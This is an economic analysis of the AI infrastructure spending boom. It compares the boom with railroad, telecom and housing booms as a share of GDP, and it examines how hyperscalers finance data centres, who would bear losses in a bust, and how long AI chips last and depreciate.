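Of the historical precedents, railroads make AI spending look smallest. Paul Kedrosky, an investor and technology analyst, estimated in 2025 that railroad investment had peaked at 6% of GDP in the late 1800s, against 1.2% for AI at the time. Willison (2025) quotes him as putting AI data centre spending at "around 20%" of the railroad peak. The five hyperscalers' 2026 capex would be about 43% of that peak, so the gap has narrowed considerably in a year.

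Official GDP figures begin in 1929, so historians have to reconstruct GDP for the 19th century, and their estimates of railroad investment's peak share of GDP vary. Ahamed put it at nearly 5%. In a column republished by Advisor Perspectives in autumn 2025, Justin Fox of Bloomberg combined an economist's 1960 study of railroad investment with modern estimates of past GDP. He found a peak close to 6% in the early 1870s, which supports Kedrosky.

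But Fox also found that railroad investment averaged only 2.4% of GDP over the 1870s and 1880s, and fell to 0.3% in the depression after the crisis of 1893. NextDraft's *The Elephant in the Boom* quotes reporting that puts the average for the 1850s at 2% a year. As a share of GDP, AI spending is therefore less than half of railroad investment in its peak year, but slightly above the railroads' average for the 1870s and 1880s.

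The average matters because analysts expect AI spending to stay high. Three years at 3% of GDP would add up to 9% of one year's GDP. At their average rate, the railroads took almost four years to spend the same share.

### Why estimates for the same boom differ

In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, Klein (2026) used official statistics instead of company accounts. In the third quarter of 2026, American businesses spent the equivalent of 2.5% of GDP on computers, telecom equipment and data centre buildings. Klein also found that six companies (the usual five and SpaceX) were investing at a rate of $1 trillion a year, or 3.0% of GDP.

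The 3.0% is the hyperscalers' worldwide capex divided by American GDP, a calculation Slok also uses. It shows how large the spending is but overstates how much of it happens in the United States, because it includes projects such as a Microsoft data centre in Ireland, which adds nothing to investment in America. The companies' capex also includes things that Klein's measure leaves out, such as Amazon's warehouses.

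Klein's 2.5% covers only the United States, but it includes ordinary computers and network equipment bought by banks, hospitals and every other kind of business. The two figures are close partly by chance, because each leaves out something the other includes.

Businesses also bought computers before the AI boom. Klein's measure held steady from 2009 to 2024, averaging 1.3% of GDP, so only about 1.2 percentage points of the 2.5% are new. At the third quarter's GDP, that is roughly $400 billion a year out of $825 billion. AI's share could be larger than this increase, since some companies may be renting AI servers instead of buying computers.

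The AI and telecom figures of 1.2% of GDP are not directly comparable, because the AI figure is an increase and the telecom figure is a total. Telecom investment rose by only 0.4 percentage points in the late 1990s, according to Slok, so the AI increase in Klein's measure is already three times as large.

### What imports do to the figures

Many of the servers and chips in American data centres come from abroad. Suppose a company spends $100 on a data centre in Ohio, with $60 going on imported servers and $40 on American construction work. Statisticians add the whole $100 to investment. They then subtract the $60 of imports, because GDP measures only what the country produces, so GDP rises by $40.

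Investment can therefore equal 2.5% of GDP without making up 2.5% of what Americans produced. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) describes imports as "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP" and reports that investment and imports both rose in the third quarter of 2026.

An estimate of AI data centre spending, based on the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, rose from 0.3% of GDP in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025, while official investment in information technology rose by only 0.4 points. The official investment figures include imported equipment, so Fox's column is wrong to give its exclusion as the main reason for the gap. GDP calculations subtract imports separately, so leaving them out of investment as well would remove them twice. The gap probably has other causes. Nvidia sells its chips worldwide, data centres include buildings and power equipment as well as computers, and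 AI spending may have replaced other spending on technology.

According to Fox, net imports of information technology products rose by almost half a percent of GDP in two years, about as much as investment in such technology did. Some of those imports were probably phones and other consumer goods, but much of the early boom's direct benefit to production still seems to have gone to other countries.

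Slok, who warns of a bust, argues that an investment adds to growth when its share of GDP rises and subtracts from growth when its share falls. Housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008, and he blames that drop for the severity of the recession. AI spending could fall about as fast as it rose.

Most of the value of an American house is produced in America, so when housing investment fell by $100, American production fell by nearly as much. If a company in Ohio cancels a data centre, a $100 fall in investment reduces American production by only $40, because the other $60 would have gone to foreign server makers. Klein's list of the companies receiving most of the extra money includes Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and TSMC in Taiwan. A fall in AI investment would therefore do less direct damage to American GDP than an equally large fall in housing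 investment, though it could do further damage through share prices and lending.

### What a share of GDP can show

Spending as a share of GDP indicates how much a bust could hurt the economy, but it is a poor guide to whether a bust will happen. Telecom investment never exceeded 1.2% of GDP, yet the long-haul carriers built far more capacity than they could sell. A bust in a small industry can ruin investors without doing much harm to anyone else, and the recession that followed the telecom bust was mild.

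A large share of GDP also doesn't prove that an investment is wasteful. An economy with a growing population has to spend several percent of GDP on housing every year. By Slok's figures, housing investment was already about 4.4% of GDP in the mid-1990s, before the housing boom began. Share of GDP doesn't show how far investment has risen above what people will pay for, which is the more useful comparison.

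Comparisons based on capital intensity and on share of GDP can also give different results. The five hyperscalers' capital spending would be about 41% of their revenue in 2026, roughly the same as the telecom industry's at its peak. But it would be more than twice as large a share of GDP as the telecom industry's was, because the hyperscalers are much bigger relative to the economy. Capital intensity should matter more to investors, and share of GDP should matter more to governments.

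### Which rankings hold up

The table below lists the main estimates. The 2026 hyperscaler row uses the five companies' capex of $834 billion, and the dot-com row uses figures from Ahamed's Fortune article for all investment in information technology.

| | Share of GDP before the boom | Peak or latest share | Rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, mid-1990s to 2005 | 4.4% | 6.6% | 2.2 |
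| Telecoms, late 1990s to 2000 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.4 |
| All information technology, 1995 to 2000 | 3% | nearly 5% | nearly 2 |
| Five hyperscalers worldwide, 2022 to 2026 | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.9 |
| Hyperscalers worldwide, 2023 to 2027 (Slok's forecast) | 0.6% | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| US computers, telecom equipment and data centres, to the third quarter of 2026 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 1.2 |

AI investment is larger than telecom investment was in 2000, whether we compare totals or increases. But so far it is well below the peaks of housing and the railroads. The highest figure, Klein's 3.0% for six companies, is about half of Kedrosky's estimate for the railroads and less than half of Slok's for housing.

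That second ranking might not last. Morgan Stanley forecasts spending of $1.8 trillion in 2028, a figure that also covers leases and smaller firms. If GDP grows by 5% a year in current dollars, that would be about 5% of GDP, as high as Ahamed's estimate of the railroad peak.

The AI boom is much bigger than the telecom part of the dot-com boom, but closer in size to the whole. Businesses in the 1990s were also buying computers and software, and by the official measure their total investment in information technology peaked at 4.6% of GDP in late 2000. Fox put the same measure at 4.4% in the second quarter of 2025, and it has almost certainly passed the old peak since then. But investment in information technology rose by nearly two percentage points of GDP in the 1990s, while Klein's measure, which excludes software, has risen by 1.2 points so far.

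Slok's claim that the AI boom is a bigger change than the housing boom holds only if the five hyperscalers spend as much in 2027 as analysts expect. Between 2022 and 2026, their capital spending will have risen by about 1.9 percentage points of GDP, slightly less than housing's 2.2. The claim also depends on counting spending abroad, since Klein's figure for spending in the United States is much further below housing's.

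It is safer to say that AI investment is growing faster than housing or telecom investment did, whether or not spending abroad is counted. Housing investment rose by 0.5 percentage points of GDP a year at its fastest, and telecom investment by about 0.15. The five hyperscalers' capex will rise by about one point in 2026. Klein's measure has risen by roughly 0.7 points a year, assuming it was still near its long-run average at the end of 2024. Railroad investment may have grown faster still, since it swung between almost 6% of GDP and 0.3%, but the decade averages that Fox and others give are too coarse to tell.

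## How is the AI buildout financed, and who would bear the losses?

The telecom carriers and shale drillers built with money from lenders and investors, and many went bankrupt when it ran out. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta paid for their data centres largely from their own profits until 2025, but much less so during 2026. People who think AI is different usually cite this self-funding as the reason.

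### How much of their cash the companies spend

In February, Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that capex would take about 92% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026. Cingari (2026) reported in *AI Overdrive* that this was a higher share than in the dot-com boom. The companies had already cut share buybacks to free up cash for capex, from 43% of their cash flow at the start of 2023 to 16% by February 2026.

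The forecast has held up so far. In the year to September, the four companies spent between $600 billion and $640 billion on capex, depending on how leases are counted, and had $62 billion of free cash flow left. Capex therefore took about 90% of their operating cash flow.

The four companies are in very different positions, though. Amazon's operating cash flow rose by $38 billion over that year, to $168.3 billion, but its capex rose by $95 billion. Capex went from 89% of operating cash flow to 125%, leaving a shortfall of $42.4 billion. Alphabet had $19.7 billion left after capex, so Microsoft and Meta must have had roughly $85 billion left between them. Oracle's planned capex is larger than its revenue, so it needs outside money however profitable it is.

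Alphabet's position changed fastest, as Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reported.

| Alphabet in 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 45.8 | 39.1 | 42.3 |
| Capex | 35.7 | 44.9 | 51.4 |
| Free cash flow | 10.1 | –5.9 | –9.1 |
| Capex as a share of operating cash flow | 78% | 115% | 121% |

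The 121% figure somewhat overstates the strain. The timing of payments such as taxes and inventory purchases can vary between quarters, and in the third quarter such changes used $17.4 billion of Alphabet's cash. Without them, capex would have been 86% of operating cash flow. But Alphabet plans to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion on capex in the fourth quarter, which is more than its third-quarter operating cash flow even without those changes.

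PIMCO, a large bond manager, disagrees with Goldman Sachs about the precedent. It expects hyperscaler capex to remain a smaller share of operating cash flow than telecom capex was in the late 1990s. The two firms probably compared different companies, since the dot-com boom also included profitable makers of computers and software. PIMCO's comparison is more useful here because telecom carriers did most of the overbuilding. But Amazon's 125% is already above the 110% to 120% that Currie gives for the energy industry's peak.

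The shortfall will probably grow. Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research expects the four companies to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). Even that spending forecast looks low, because the companies' guidance for 2026 and Fitzgerald's forecast of $1 trillion for 2027 add up to more than $1.7 trillion before any spending in 2028.

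### Bonds and new shares

In May the Economist's columnist counted $260 billion of bonds, $820 billion of future leases and $680 billion of other commitments. Central banks have since published higher figures, although these cover slightly different things.

The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default.

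The US Federal Reserve gives a much higher share, attributing about 31% of this year's investment-grade issuance to "advanced computing", up from less than 6% in 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). The Fed leaves out banks, which issue a lot of bonds, and counts chipmakers and other technology companies as well as hyperscalers. By its count, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023.

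Investors have bought these bonds readily. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* notes that most hyperscalers have low debt and credit ratings of AA– or better. Hyperscalers also accounted for only 3% of outstanding US investment-grade debt at the end of 2025.

Selling new shares is safer for a company than borrowing, because it never has to repay shareholders. Alphabet raised just under $85 billion this way in the second quarter and another $12.4 billion in the third, when it also sold $28.7 billion of notes and bought back no shares. Its free cash flow for the first nine months was about minus $5 billion, so it raised most of this money ahead of need or for other purposes. The large sums show that its managers expect to need far more cash than the business will generate, not that the company was running out.

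### Leases and purchase commitments

A company that signs a lease on an unbuilt data centre doesn't have to record a liability until the landlord hands the building over. Until then, the lease appears only in the notes to the accounts.

These leases have grown quickly. Moody's, the rating agency, counted $662 billion of them at the five largest hyperscalers at the end of 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). PIMCO's figure rose from $675 billion at the end of February to $822 billion after the next set of quarterly filings, and the higher figure matches the Economist's. The Fed's count for the middle of the year exceeds $1 trillion, but it covers the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom as well as the same five companies, so some of the increase may come from the larger group.

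The Fed also found more than $2 trillion of guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts at the seven companies. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer must pay for an agreed amount of chips, electricity or computing even if it no longer wants them. The companies can therefore slow only the orders they haven't yet committed to, which weakens one of their main defences against overbuilding. Hood, for example, told investors that Microsoft could slow its chip orders if demand fell short.

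The seven companies' ordinary debt should pass $800 billion by the end of the year, bringing their total debts and commitments to about $3.8 trillion. The Bank of England's total for the five hyperscalers and SpaceX is just over $4 trillion, though the Bank does not present this as an estimate of losses (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*).

There are good reasons not to treat the whole $4 trillion as debt. Most of it pays for things the companies have yet to receive, and some of those will earn money. The Fed also doesn't discount its figures for leases and contracts, so a dollar due in 15 years counts the same as a dollar due today. For example, a 15-year lease at $10 a year counts as $150, but a company that could earn 5% a year on its money would need only $104 now to make all the payments.

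Some of the commitments are also between the companies themselves. Amazon's cloud division signed new agreements with Meta, Nvidia and Oracle in the third quarter. If Meta promises to buy computing from Amazon, that adds to both Meta's commitments and Amazon's future revenue.

### Meta's Louisiana data centre

Companies can also keep debt off their balance sheets by borrowing through a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle. Shale producers used this kind of company for pipelines. In October 2025 Meta set one up with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to build a data centre campus in Louisiana for about $27 billion. The funds own 80% of the vehicle and Meta owns 20%. Bond investors, led by PIMCO, lent it most of the money.

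Meta rents the campus, but the first lease lasts only four years, after which Meta can extend it or leave. Lenders whose loans take decades to repay would normally refuse such terms. Meta therefore gave them a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover part of the shortfall if it leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount.

The table shows how such a guarantee would divide the losses if a vehicle built a $100 data centre with $80 from lenders and $20 from its owners, and the tenant guaranteed a value of $70. This simplified example ignores rent and any debt the vehicle has already repaid.

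| Value when the tenant leaves | $90 | $70 | $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners lose | $10 | $20 | $20 |
| Lenders lose | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Tenant pays | $0 | $0 | $30 |

The owners lose first and the lenders next. Below $70, the tenant bears all further losses, even though it borrowed nothing. A real guarantee usually has a cap, so the lenders would start losing again in an extreme fall.

The Fed's report says such arrangements let companies with strong credit support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect" on their own balance sheets. The guarantee costs the tenant nothing while data centres are scarce and valuable, but it becomes expensive when there are too many, and the tenant's own data centres will probably be worth less then too.

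### Suppliers that invest in their customers

When a cloud company invests in an AI developer that rents its servers (the "revenue recycling" that Perkins described), it takes a risk similar to the one Lucent and Nortel took when they lent to new telecom carriers. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and a customer, and is left with the servers it bought to serve that customer.

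PIMCO warns that supplier-financed demand "is not the same as organic demand" and can keep a boom going for a time without justifying it.

An AI developer has longer to find customers when a supplier buys its shares instead of lending it money, because it owes shareholders no payments. A carrier that missed a loan payment could end up in bankruptcy court. The supplier takes more risk by buying shares, because if the developer goes bankrupt, shareholders get nothing until every lender has been repaid. It can also gain much more if the developer succeeds. Amazon recorded a $9.5 billion gain on its investments in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025.

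These gains raise a cloud company's reported profit during the boom, and losses would lower it in a bust. Alphabet recorded a gain of $10.9 billion on shares it held in other companies in the third quarter of 2025, and a loss of $8.7 billion a year later.

Chipmakers' guarantees are closer to what Lucent did. Small computing companies and AI developers often borrow to buy chips, using the chips as collateral. According to a summary of the Fed's report by the Chinese business news site Yicai (2026), chipmakers frequently guarantee the resale value of that collateral and often own shares in the borrower. The Fed concludes that these companies could be much more exposed to a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest.

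The chipmaker would have to pay out just as its own sales fell, because when there are too many chips, resale prices drop and customers stop ordering new ones.

The cloud companies also depend on very few AI developers. Much of Microsoft's backlog comes from OpenAI alone, whereas Lucent's loans and guarantees were spread across many carriers. Microsoft can afford a much larger loss than Lucent could, but OpenAI's failure would hurt it more than the failure of Winstar, one of those carriers, hurt Lucent.

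### Who would lose if AI revenue disappoints

Shareholders would lose first and probably most. According to the Bank of England's July figures, AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, which makes up about half the value of the world's listed shares. So around a quarter of the world's stock market wealth is in American AI companies, and anyone whose pension is invested in a global index fund owns shares in them.

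In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value. Telecom shares worldwide lost about as much in dollars during their entire bust, when the stock market was much smaller. Prices have since partly recovered, and the Bank of England found little damage to other markets. Investors can evidently lose heavily on AI shares without causing a wider crisis, at least when the fall is brief.

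Holders of the hyperscalers' own bonds are much safer, since Alphabet or Microsoft would have to lose most of its business before it failed to repay. Bondholders could still lose money without a default if they had to sell early. The Bank of England modelled an AI crash in which the extra interest companies pay compared with governments rises by 3.5 percentage points. If the yield on a ten-year bond rose by that much, from 5% to 8.5%, its price would fall by about 23%.

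Default is a bigger danger for the riskier debt of data centre developers, special-purpose vehicles and smaller cloud providers. The Fed reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold much of it. Private credit funds lend investors' money to companies without going through banks or public bond markets. The share of private credit that financed AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, according to an OECD estimate that the Bank of England cites. Savers and policyholders could therefore bear some of the losses, even if they have never bought technology shares.

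Landlords are in a similar position. A landlord typically signs a tenant, borrows against the promised rent and then builds. If the tenant is Microsoft, the rent is fairly secure for as long as the lease lasts. If the tenant is an AI developer or a small cloud provider, the rent depends on that company's survival, and after a default the landlord may have to find a new tenant in a glutted market. Even a landlord with a strong tenant is at risk if the lease ends before the loan is repaid.

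Banks have lent less than the bond market, but they are still heavily involved. The Chicago Fed put large American banks' commitments to AI-related businesses at about $450 billion in late 2025, of which borrowers had drawn only $150 billion. Companies tend to draw on their credit lines when other lenders turn them away, so the banks' exposure could rise quickly in a crisis. The Fed's newer figure is close to $1 trillion, but it also includes loans to electricity companies and private credit funds, so banks haven't necessarily doubled their lending in a year.

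Chipmakers would lose sales, as well as money on their investments and guarantees. The hyperscalers could protect themselves by buying less equipment, as the telecom carriers did, but that would reduce sales for Nvidia and the companies that make memory chips and networking equipment.

AI developers might be hit hardest. They need new investment to cover their losses, and they have promised to buy far more computing than their sales can yet pay for. If investors stopped funding them, they would have to renegotiate those contracts or go bankrupt, and the cloud companies would lose part of their $2 trillion backlog.

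Nobody can add up these losses in advance, because the same loss can appear in several places. When an AI developer fails, its shareholders, its cloud provider, the provider's landlord and the landlord's lenders may all lose money from one unpaid bill. Fed governor Michael Barr warned in November that this kind of opacity can make a sell-off worse, since "it is hard to know where risk resides". Fellow governor Lisa Cook said a year earlier that complex links with indebted financial firms give private credit losses more ways to spread, Treasury Today reported.

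### Can the largest companies absorb the losses?

If the four largest hyperscalers wrote off half of what they planned to buy in 2026, they would lose about $365 billion, or a little over half of one year's operating cash flow. That would be one of the largest losses in business history, but it would not bankrupt them.

The companies could also stop expanding. They now spend about 90% of their operating cash flow on capex, so a sharp cut would free hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The shale drillers couldn't do this, because their output fell by a third within a year if they stopped drilling. Many of the new telecom carriers had too little revenue to pay their interest even after they stopped building. Alphabet's Google Services division, which includes Search and YouTube, earned $39.2 billion in operating profit in the third quarter, and most of that would continue even if every AI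 project failed.

Financial commitments have weakened this defence over the past year. If the $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that the Fed counted fell due evenly over ten years, the payments would be $300 billion a year, less than half of the four companies' current operating cash flow. Over five years, they would be $600 billion a year, or nearly all of it. The real burden would be lighter, since other companies owe part of the $3 trillion and many of the guarantees will never cost anything. But some of today's operating cash flow comes from AI revenue, so a bust would reduce the cash available when the payments came due.

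The argument also applies only to the strongest companies. Oracle has much less profit to absorb losses, and the smaller cloud providers have even less. A strong company may also choose not to absorb a loss it could afford. If Meta no longer needs the Louisiana campus, it can leave at the end of a lease term, pay what it owes under the guarantee, and let the vehicle's owners and lenders bear the rest of the loss.

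PIMCO judges that today's boom is "more disciplined and far more financeable" than the telecom boom. As the main lender to the Louisiana vehicle, PIMCO has an interest in saying so, but the evidence on cash flow supports that view for the largest companies. The main spenders are much less likely to go bankrupt than the telecom carriers were. Their shareholders would probably take most of the direct losses, while bankruptcies would occur mainly among the AI developers, small cloud providers and landlords that depend on the main spenders.

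The trend in outside financing is less reassuring. The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with outside investors providing about half of the money. By July 2026, the Bank judged that falling free cash flow was making the hyperscalers more dependent on favourable credit markets. Its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

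The Bank's July report also estimated how a crash would affect people with no stake in AI. In its scenario, American shares fall by 45% over six quarters and British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. Falling share prices cause about 36% of the damage to Britain's economy, and higher corporate borrowing costs cause about 50%. The Bank expects Britain's banks to survive because they had already passed stress tests at least as severe. Much of the cost would fall on ordinary businesses that had to pay more for loans, and on their workers.

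## How long do AI chips last compared with fibre and oil wells?

The cost of building too early depends on how long the asset lasts. Suppose a company spends $100 on chips that last five years and $100 on fibre cable that lasts 25, and demand arrives three years later than it expected. By then the chips have lost 60% of their life and the cable 12%, so the company has wasted $60 on chips and $12 on cable. It has also gone three years without a return on either.

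Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, estimates that demand for the fibre laid in the 1990s took about a decade to arrive, or 40% of the fibre's 25-year life. Many of the companies that laid the cables went bankrupt, but the next owners could still use them for some 15 years, whereas few AI chips would be worth running after a decade.

Shale wells lose value as companies pump out the oil, whereas AI chips lose value even when idle because newer chips keep arriving. The International Energy Agency's estimates imply that if companies stopped investing, shale output would fall to little more than half its current level after two years. Drillers therefore sell much of a fracked well's oil at whatever price holds in its first few years. But a driller who expects a better price can leave the oil in the ground, if lenders allow it.

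### What the money buys

A data centre contains both short-lived and long-lived assets. S&P Global (2026) reports that about 60% of Alphabet's planned capex for 2026 will go on servers and the rest on data centres and networking equipment. Networking equipment wears out about as fast as servers do, so including it would put Alphabet's share of spending on short-lived assets above 60%. Microsoft spent roughly two-thirds of its capex from April to June on short-lived assets, mainly processors.

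The rough split below is based on these figures. The companies don't report power connections separately, so the 10% share and 30-year life used for those connections are assumptions. They make little difference to the calculations that follow.

| | Share of spending | Life | Share of life lost in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | 65% | 6 years | 50% |
| Buildings and cooling | 25% | 25 years | 12% |
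| Power connections | 10% | 30 years | 10% |
| Whole data centre | 100% | | about 37% |

A data centre that stands idle for its first three years loses about three times as large a share of its value as a fibre cable left idle for the same period. The owner can reduce the loss by constructing the building first and ordering the chips later, since chips take much less time to get than buildings and grid connections.

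The equipment built in older investment booms lasted even longer. The investor Brightman, quoted in Fortune (2026), said companies depreciated steel mills and rail tracks over 40 to 45 years.

### Useful lives in the companies' accounts

In the early 2020s, the hyperscalers increased their estimates of how long their servers would last from three or four years to five or six, which lowered yearly depreciation and raised profits.

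| | Life of servers and networking equipment | Last known change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | Raised from 4 in 2023 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | Upper end raised from 4 in July 2022 |
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | Cut from 6 to 5 for some equipment in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Raised in January 2025 |

Small changes in these estimates can change a company's annual depreciation by billions of dollars. *The Useful Life Question* reports that Alphabet's extension cut its 2023 depreciation by $3.9 billion. Hudson Labs found in Meta's annual report that Meta's extension cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion.

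Amazon shortened its useful-life estimates for servers and networking equipment in the same month that Meta lengthened its own, citing the faster pace of AI development. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* puts the cost at $1.4 billion of extra depreciation in 2025. Amazon had also just taken a charge of about $920 million for equipment it decided to retire early.

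Microsoft did not change the useful life it assumes for its servers, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*, but it raised the figure for data centres from 15 to 25 years. That reduces annual depreciation on a $100 building from $6.67 to $4. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected the change to bring only a minimal benefit to operating income in the first year.

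### Do the accounts understate depreciation?

Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the American housing crash of 2008, thinks the big technology companies depreciate their servers over too many years. In November 2025 he called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The two worst cases in The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings* are Oracle and Meta, which by his estimate would overstate their profits by 26.9% and 20.8% by 2028. Burry reasons that Nvidia replaces its products every two or three years, so a chip on a six-year schedule soon has to compete with much better ones.

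Burry's total looks small next to the companies' latest plans. Fitzgerald puts the midpoint of the four largest companies' 2026 spending guidance at $730 billion. If 65% of that buys chips and servers, the yearly depreciation on them is $79 billion over six years or $158 billion over three. If all of this equipment lasts only three years, depreciating it over six would understate depreciation by $79 billion a year on 2026 purchases alone.

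The chips themselves last well beyond three years. Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that cloud companies retired three older models of GPU (graphics processing unit, the main type of AI chip) seven to nine years after launch, while the chips still worked. These ages slightly overstate how long the chips were used, because a cloud company that bought a model two years after launch used it for two years less.

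Zeoli also corrects a widely repeated claim that 9% of AI chips fail each year. The figure comes from a Meta training run on 16,384 chips, in which faulty chips and memory caused 220 stoppages in 54 days. But most of those chips needed only a restart. An American research computing centre that counted replacements replaced 0.36% of one chip model and 0.82% of a newer one per year. The second rate is very rough because it is based on about two failed cards, but it is far below 9%.

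The companies and their defenders also argue that chips too slow to train the newest models can still do easier work, such as answering users' questions or ranking advertisements. theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, expects this to keep chips useful, though it thinks Nvidia's faster releases will shorten the period over which companies depreciate them from six years to about five. The research firm Alpine Macro called the fears overstated, according to Fortune (2025). Nadella said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

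Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, replies that a company's accounts can be wrong even if its chips still work, and that correct accounts don't prove the investment was worthwhile. The second point is the one that matters for overbuilding, because a company can estimate the useful life of its servers correctly and still earn less on them than its investors could have earned elsewhere.

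Zeoli objects to the accounts because chips earn most of their money early. Suppose a server lasts six years and its income, after running costs, falls by 30% a year. It earns about three-quarters of its lifetime income in the first three years, but straight-line depreciation charges only half of its cost over those years. The accounts therefore overstate early profits and understate later ones, even though the six-year life is correct. Early income also makes delays in demand more expensive. If demand came three years late for a five-year chip with the same pattern of income, the owner would lose 79% of the chip's lifetime income, compared with 60% if income were spread evenly.

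Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, defends the companies' estimates. A useful life is the time a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can honestly choose different lives for the same chip. Amazon, for example, rents its chips to customers who may want the newest model, while Meta uses its own mainly to run its apps. Cooper adds that managers have a reason to be realistic, because overestimating a chip's life eventually causes a visible loss.

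That loss can be sudden. A $100 server depreciated evenly over six years costs $16.67 a year. If the company decides after three years that the server will last only one more, it expenses the remaining $50 in the fourth year, three times the earlier annual charge.

Cooper is more worried about buildings. American accounting rules, unlike international ones, don't require a company to depreciate each major part of an asset separately. Suppose a $100 data centre has a $60 shell that lasts 40 years and $40 of cooling equipment that lasts ten. Depreciating them separately gives an annual charge of $5.50. Depreciating everything over the average life of 28 years, weighted by cost, gives a charge of only $3.57, which overstates profits in the early years.

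### What old chips rent for

A customer who pays to rent an old chip evidently still finds it useful, so rental prices are a good test of the three-year claim. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 cloud providers advertise.

| Median rent per chip per hour | October 2024 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips released in 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 | +157% |
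| Chips released from 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 | +19% |
| Older chips | $1.77 | $1.06 | –40% |

The middle row is evidence against Burry's claim, because its models came out three to six years ago and rent for more than they did two years earlier. The medians are only a rough guide, since the list of providers and models changes from month to month. These changes probably exaggerate the rise for the newest chips, because several of those models were not yet on the market in October 2024.

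Rental prices for a single model over a longer period look worse. Nvidia's H100, the chip that many AI companies bought in 2023, rented for $6.62 an hour late that year and $2.83 in February 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures quoted by IntuitionLabs. That is a fall of 57%, whereas six-year depreciation would have reduced the chip's book value by a little over a third in the same time. But there was a severe shortage in late 2023, so the starting price was unusually high.

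Another shortage followed in spring 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared trying to rent a cluster of chips to trying to buy drugs. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, reported that the rent for Nvidia's B200 chip rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks, while its premium over the previous generation, Hopper, rose from $0.28 to $1.80. Hopper rents therefore rose too, from about $2.03 to $3.15, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said a year earlier that "you couldn't give Hoppers away".

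The 2026 rents show that old chips keep their value while new ones are scarce, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen in a glut. If anyone could rent the newest chips cheaply, few customers would want older ones that use more electricity for the same work, and the oldest would sit idle first.

Resale prices would be a useful second test, but Rajgopal warns that few people buy used AI chips, so prices swing with each shortage and glut. A chip designed for one company's systems may also be worth far more to that company than to any buyer.

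### How much must $100 billion of capex earn?

Suppose a company spends $100 billion in the proportions given earlier: $65 billion on chips and servers, $25 billion on buildings and $10 billion on power connections. Its investors want a return of 10% a year before tax. The yearly income needed to repay a cost *C* over *n* years with a return *r* is *C* × *r* ÷ (1 – (1 + *r*)^–*n*).

If the chips last six years, the formula gives $14.9 billion a year. It gives only $3.8 billion a year for the buildings and power connections combined, even though they cost more than half as much as the chips, because that cost can be recovered over decades.

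The company also has to pay for electricity, staff and other running costs. *What Does Hyperscaler Capex Have to Earn?* (Shipp and Beale, 2026), an analysis for the brokerage LPL, models an average of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses. In its consensus forecast for 2030, operating profit is about 36% of revenue and depreciation is 32%, which leaves about a third for running costs. In the example, that is $9.4 billion a year.

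| Life of the chips | Income needed for chips | For buildings and power | Running costs | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $14.9 billion | $3.8 billion | $9.4 billion | $28.1 billion |
| 5 years | $17.1 billion | $3.8 billion | $9.4 billion | $30.3 billion |
| 4 years | $20.5 billion | $3.8 billion | $9.4 billion | $33.7 billion |
| 3 years | $26.1 billion | $3.8 billion | $9.4 billion | $39.3 billion |

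If the chips last three years instead of six, the annual revenue needed rises by 40%, from $28.1 billion to $39.3 billion. The increase is less than double because running costs stay the same and investors who get their money back sooner need less total return. With six-year chips, recovering the original $100 billion with no return would take $21.5 billion a year.

Running costs matter as much as chip life. In 2025 they were about 52% of revenue at LPL's average cloud business. At that share, the company would need $39 billion a year in revenue even if its chips lasted six years.

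The calculation also assumes that revenue stays level and that new chips cost the same as old ones. If revenue fell by 30% a year instead, the company would need about $41 billion in the first year. H100 rents fell at roughly that rate until February 2026 but have risen since, so this is a pessimistic case.

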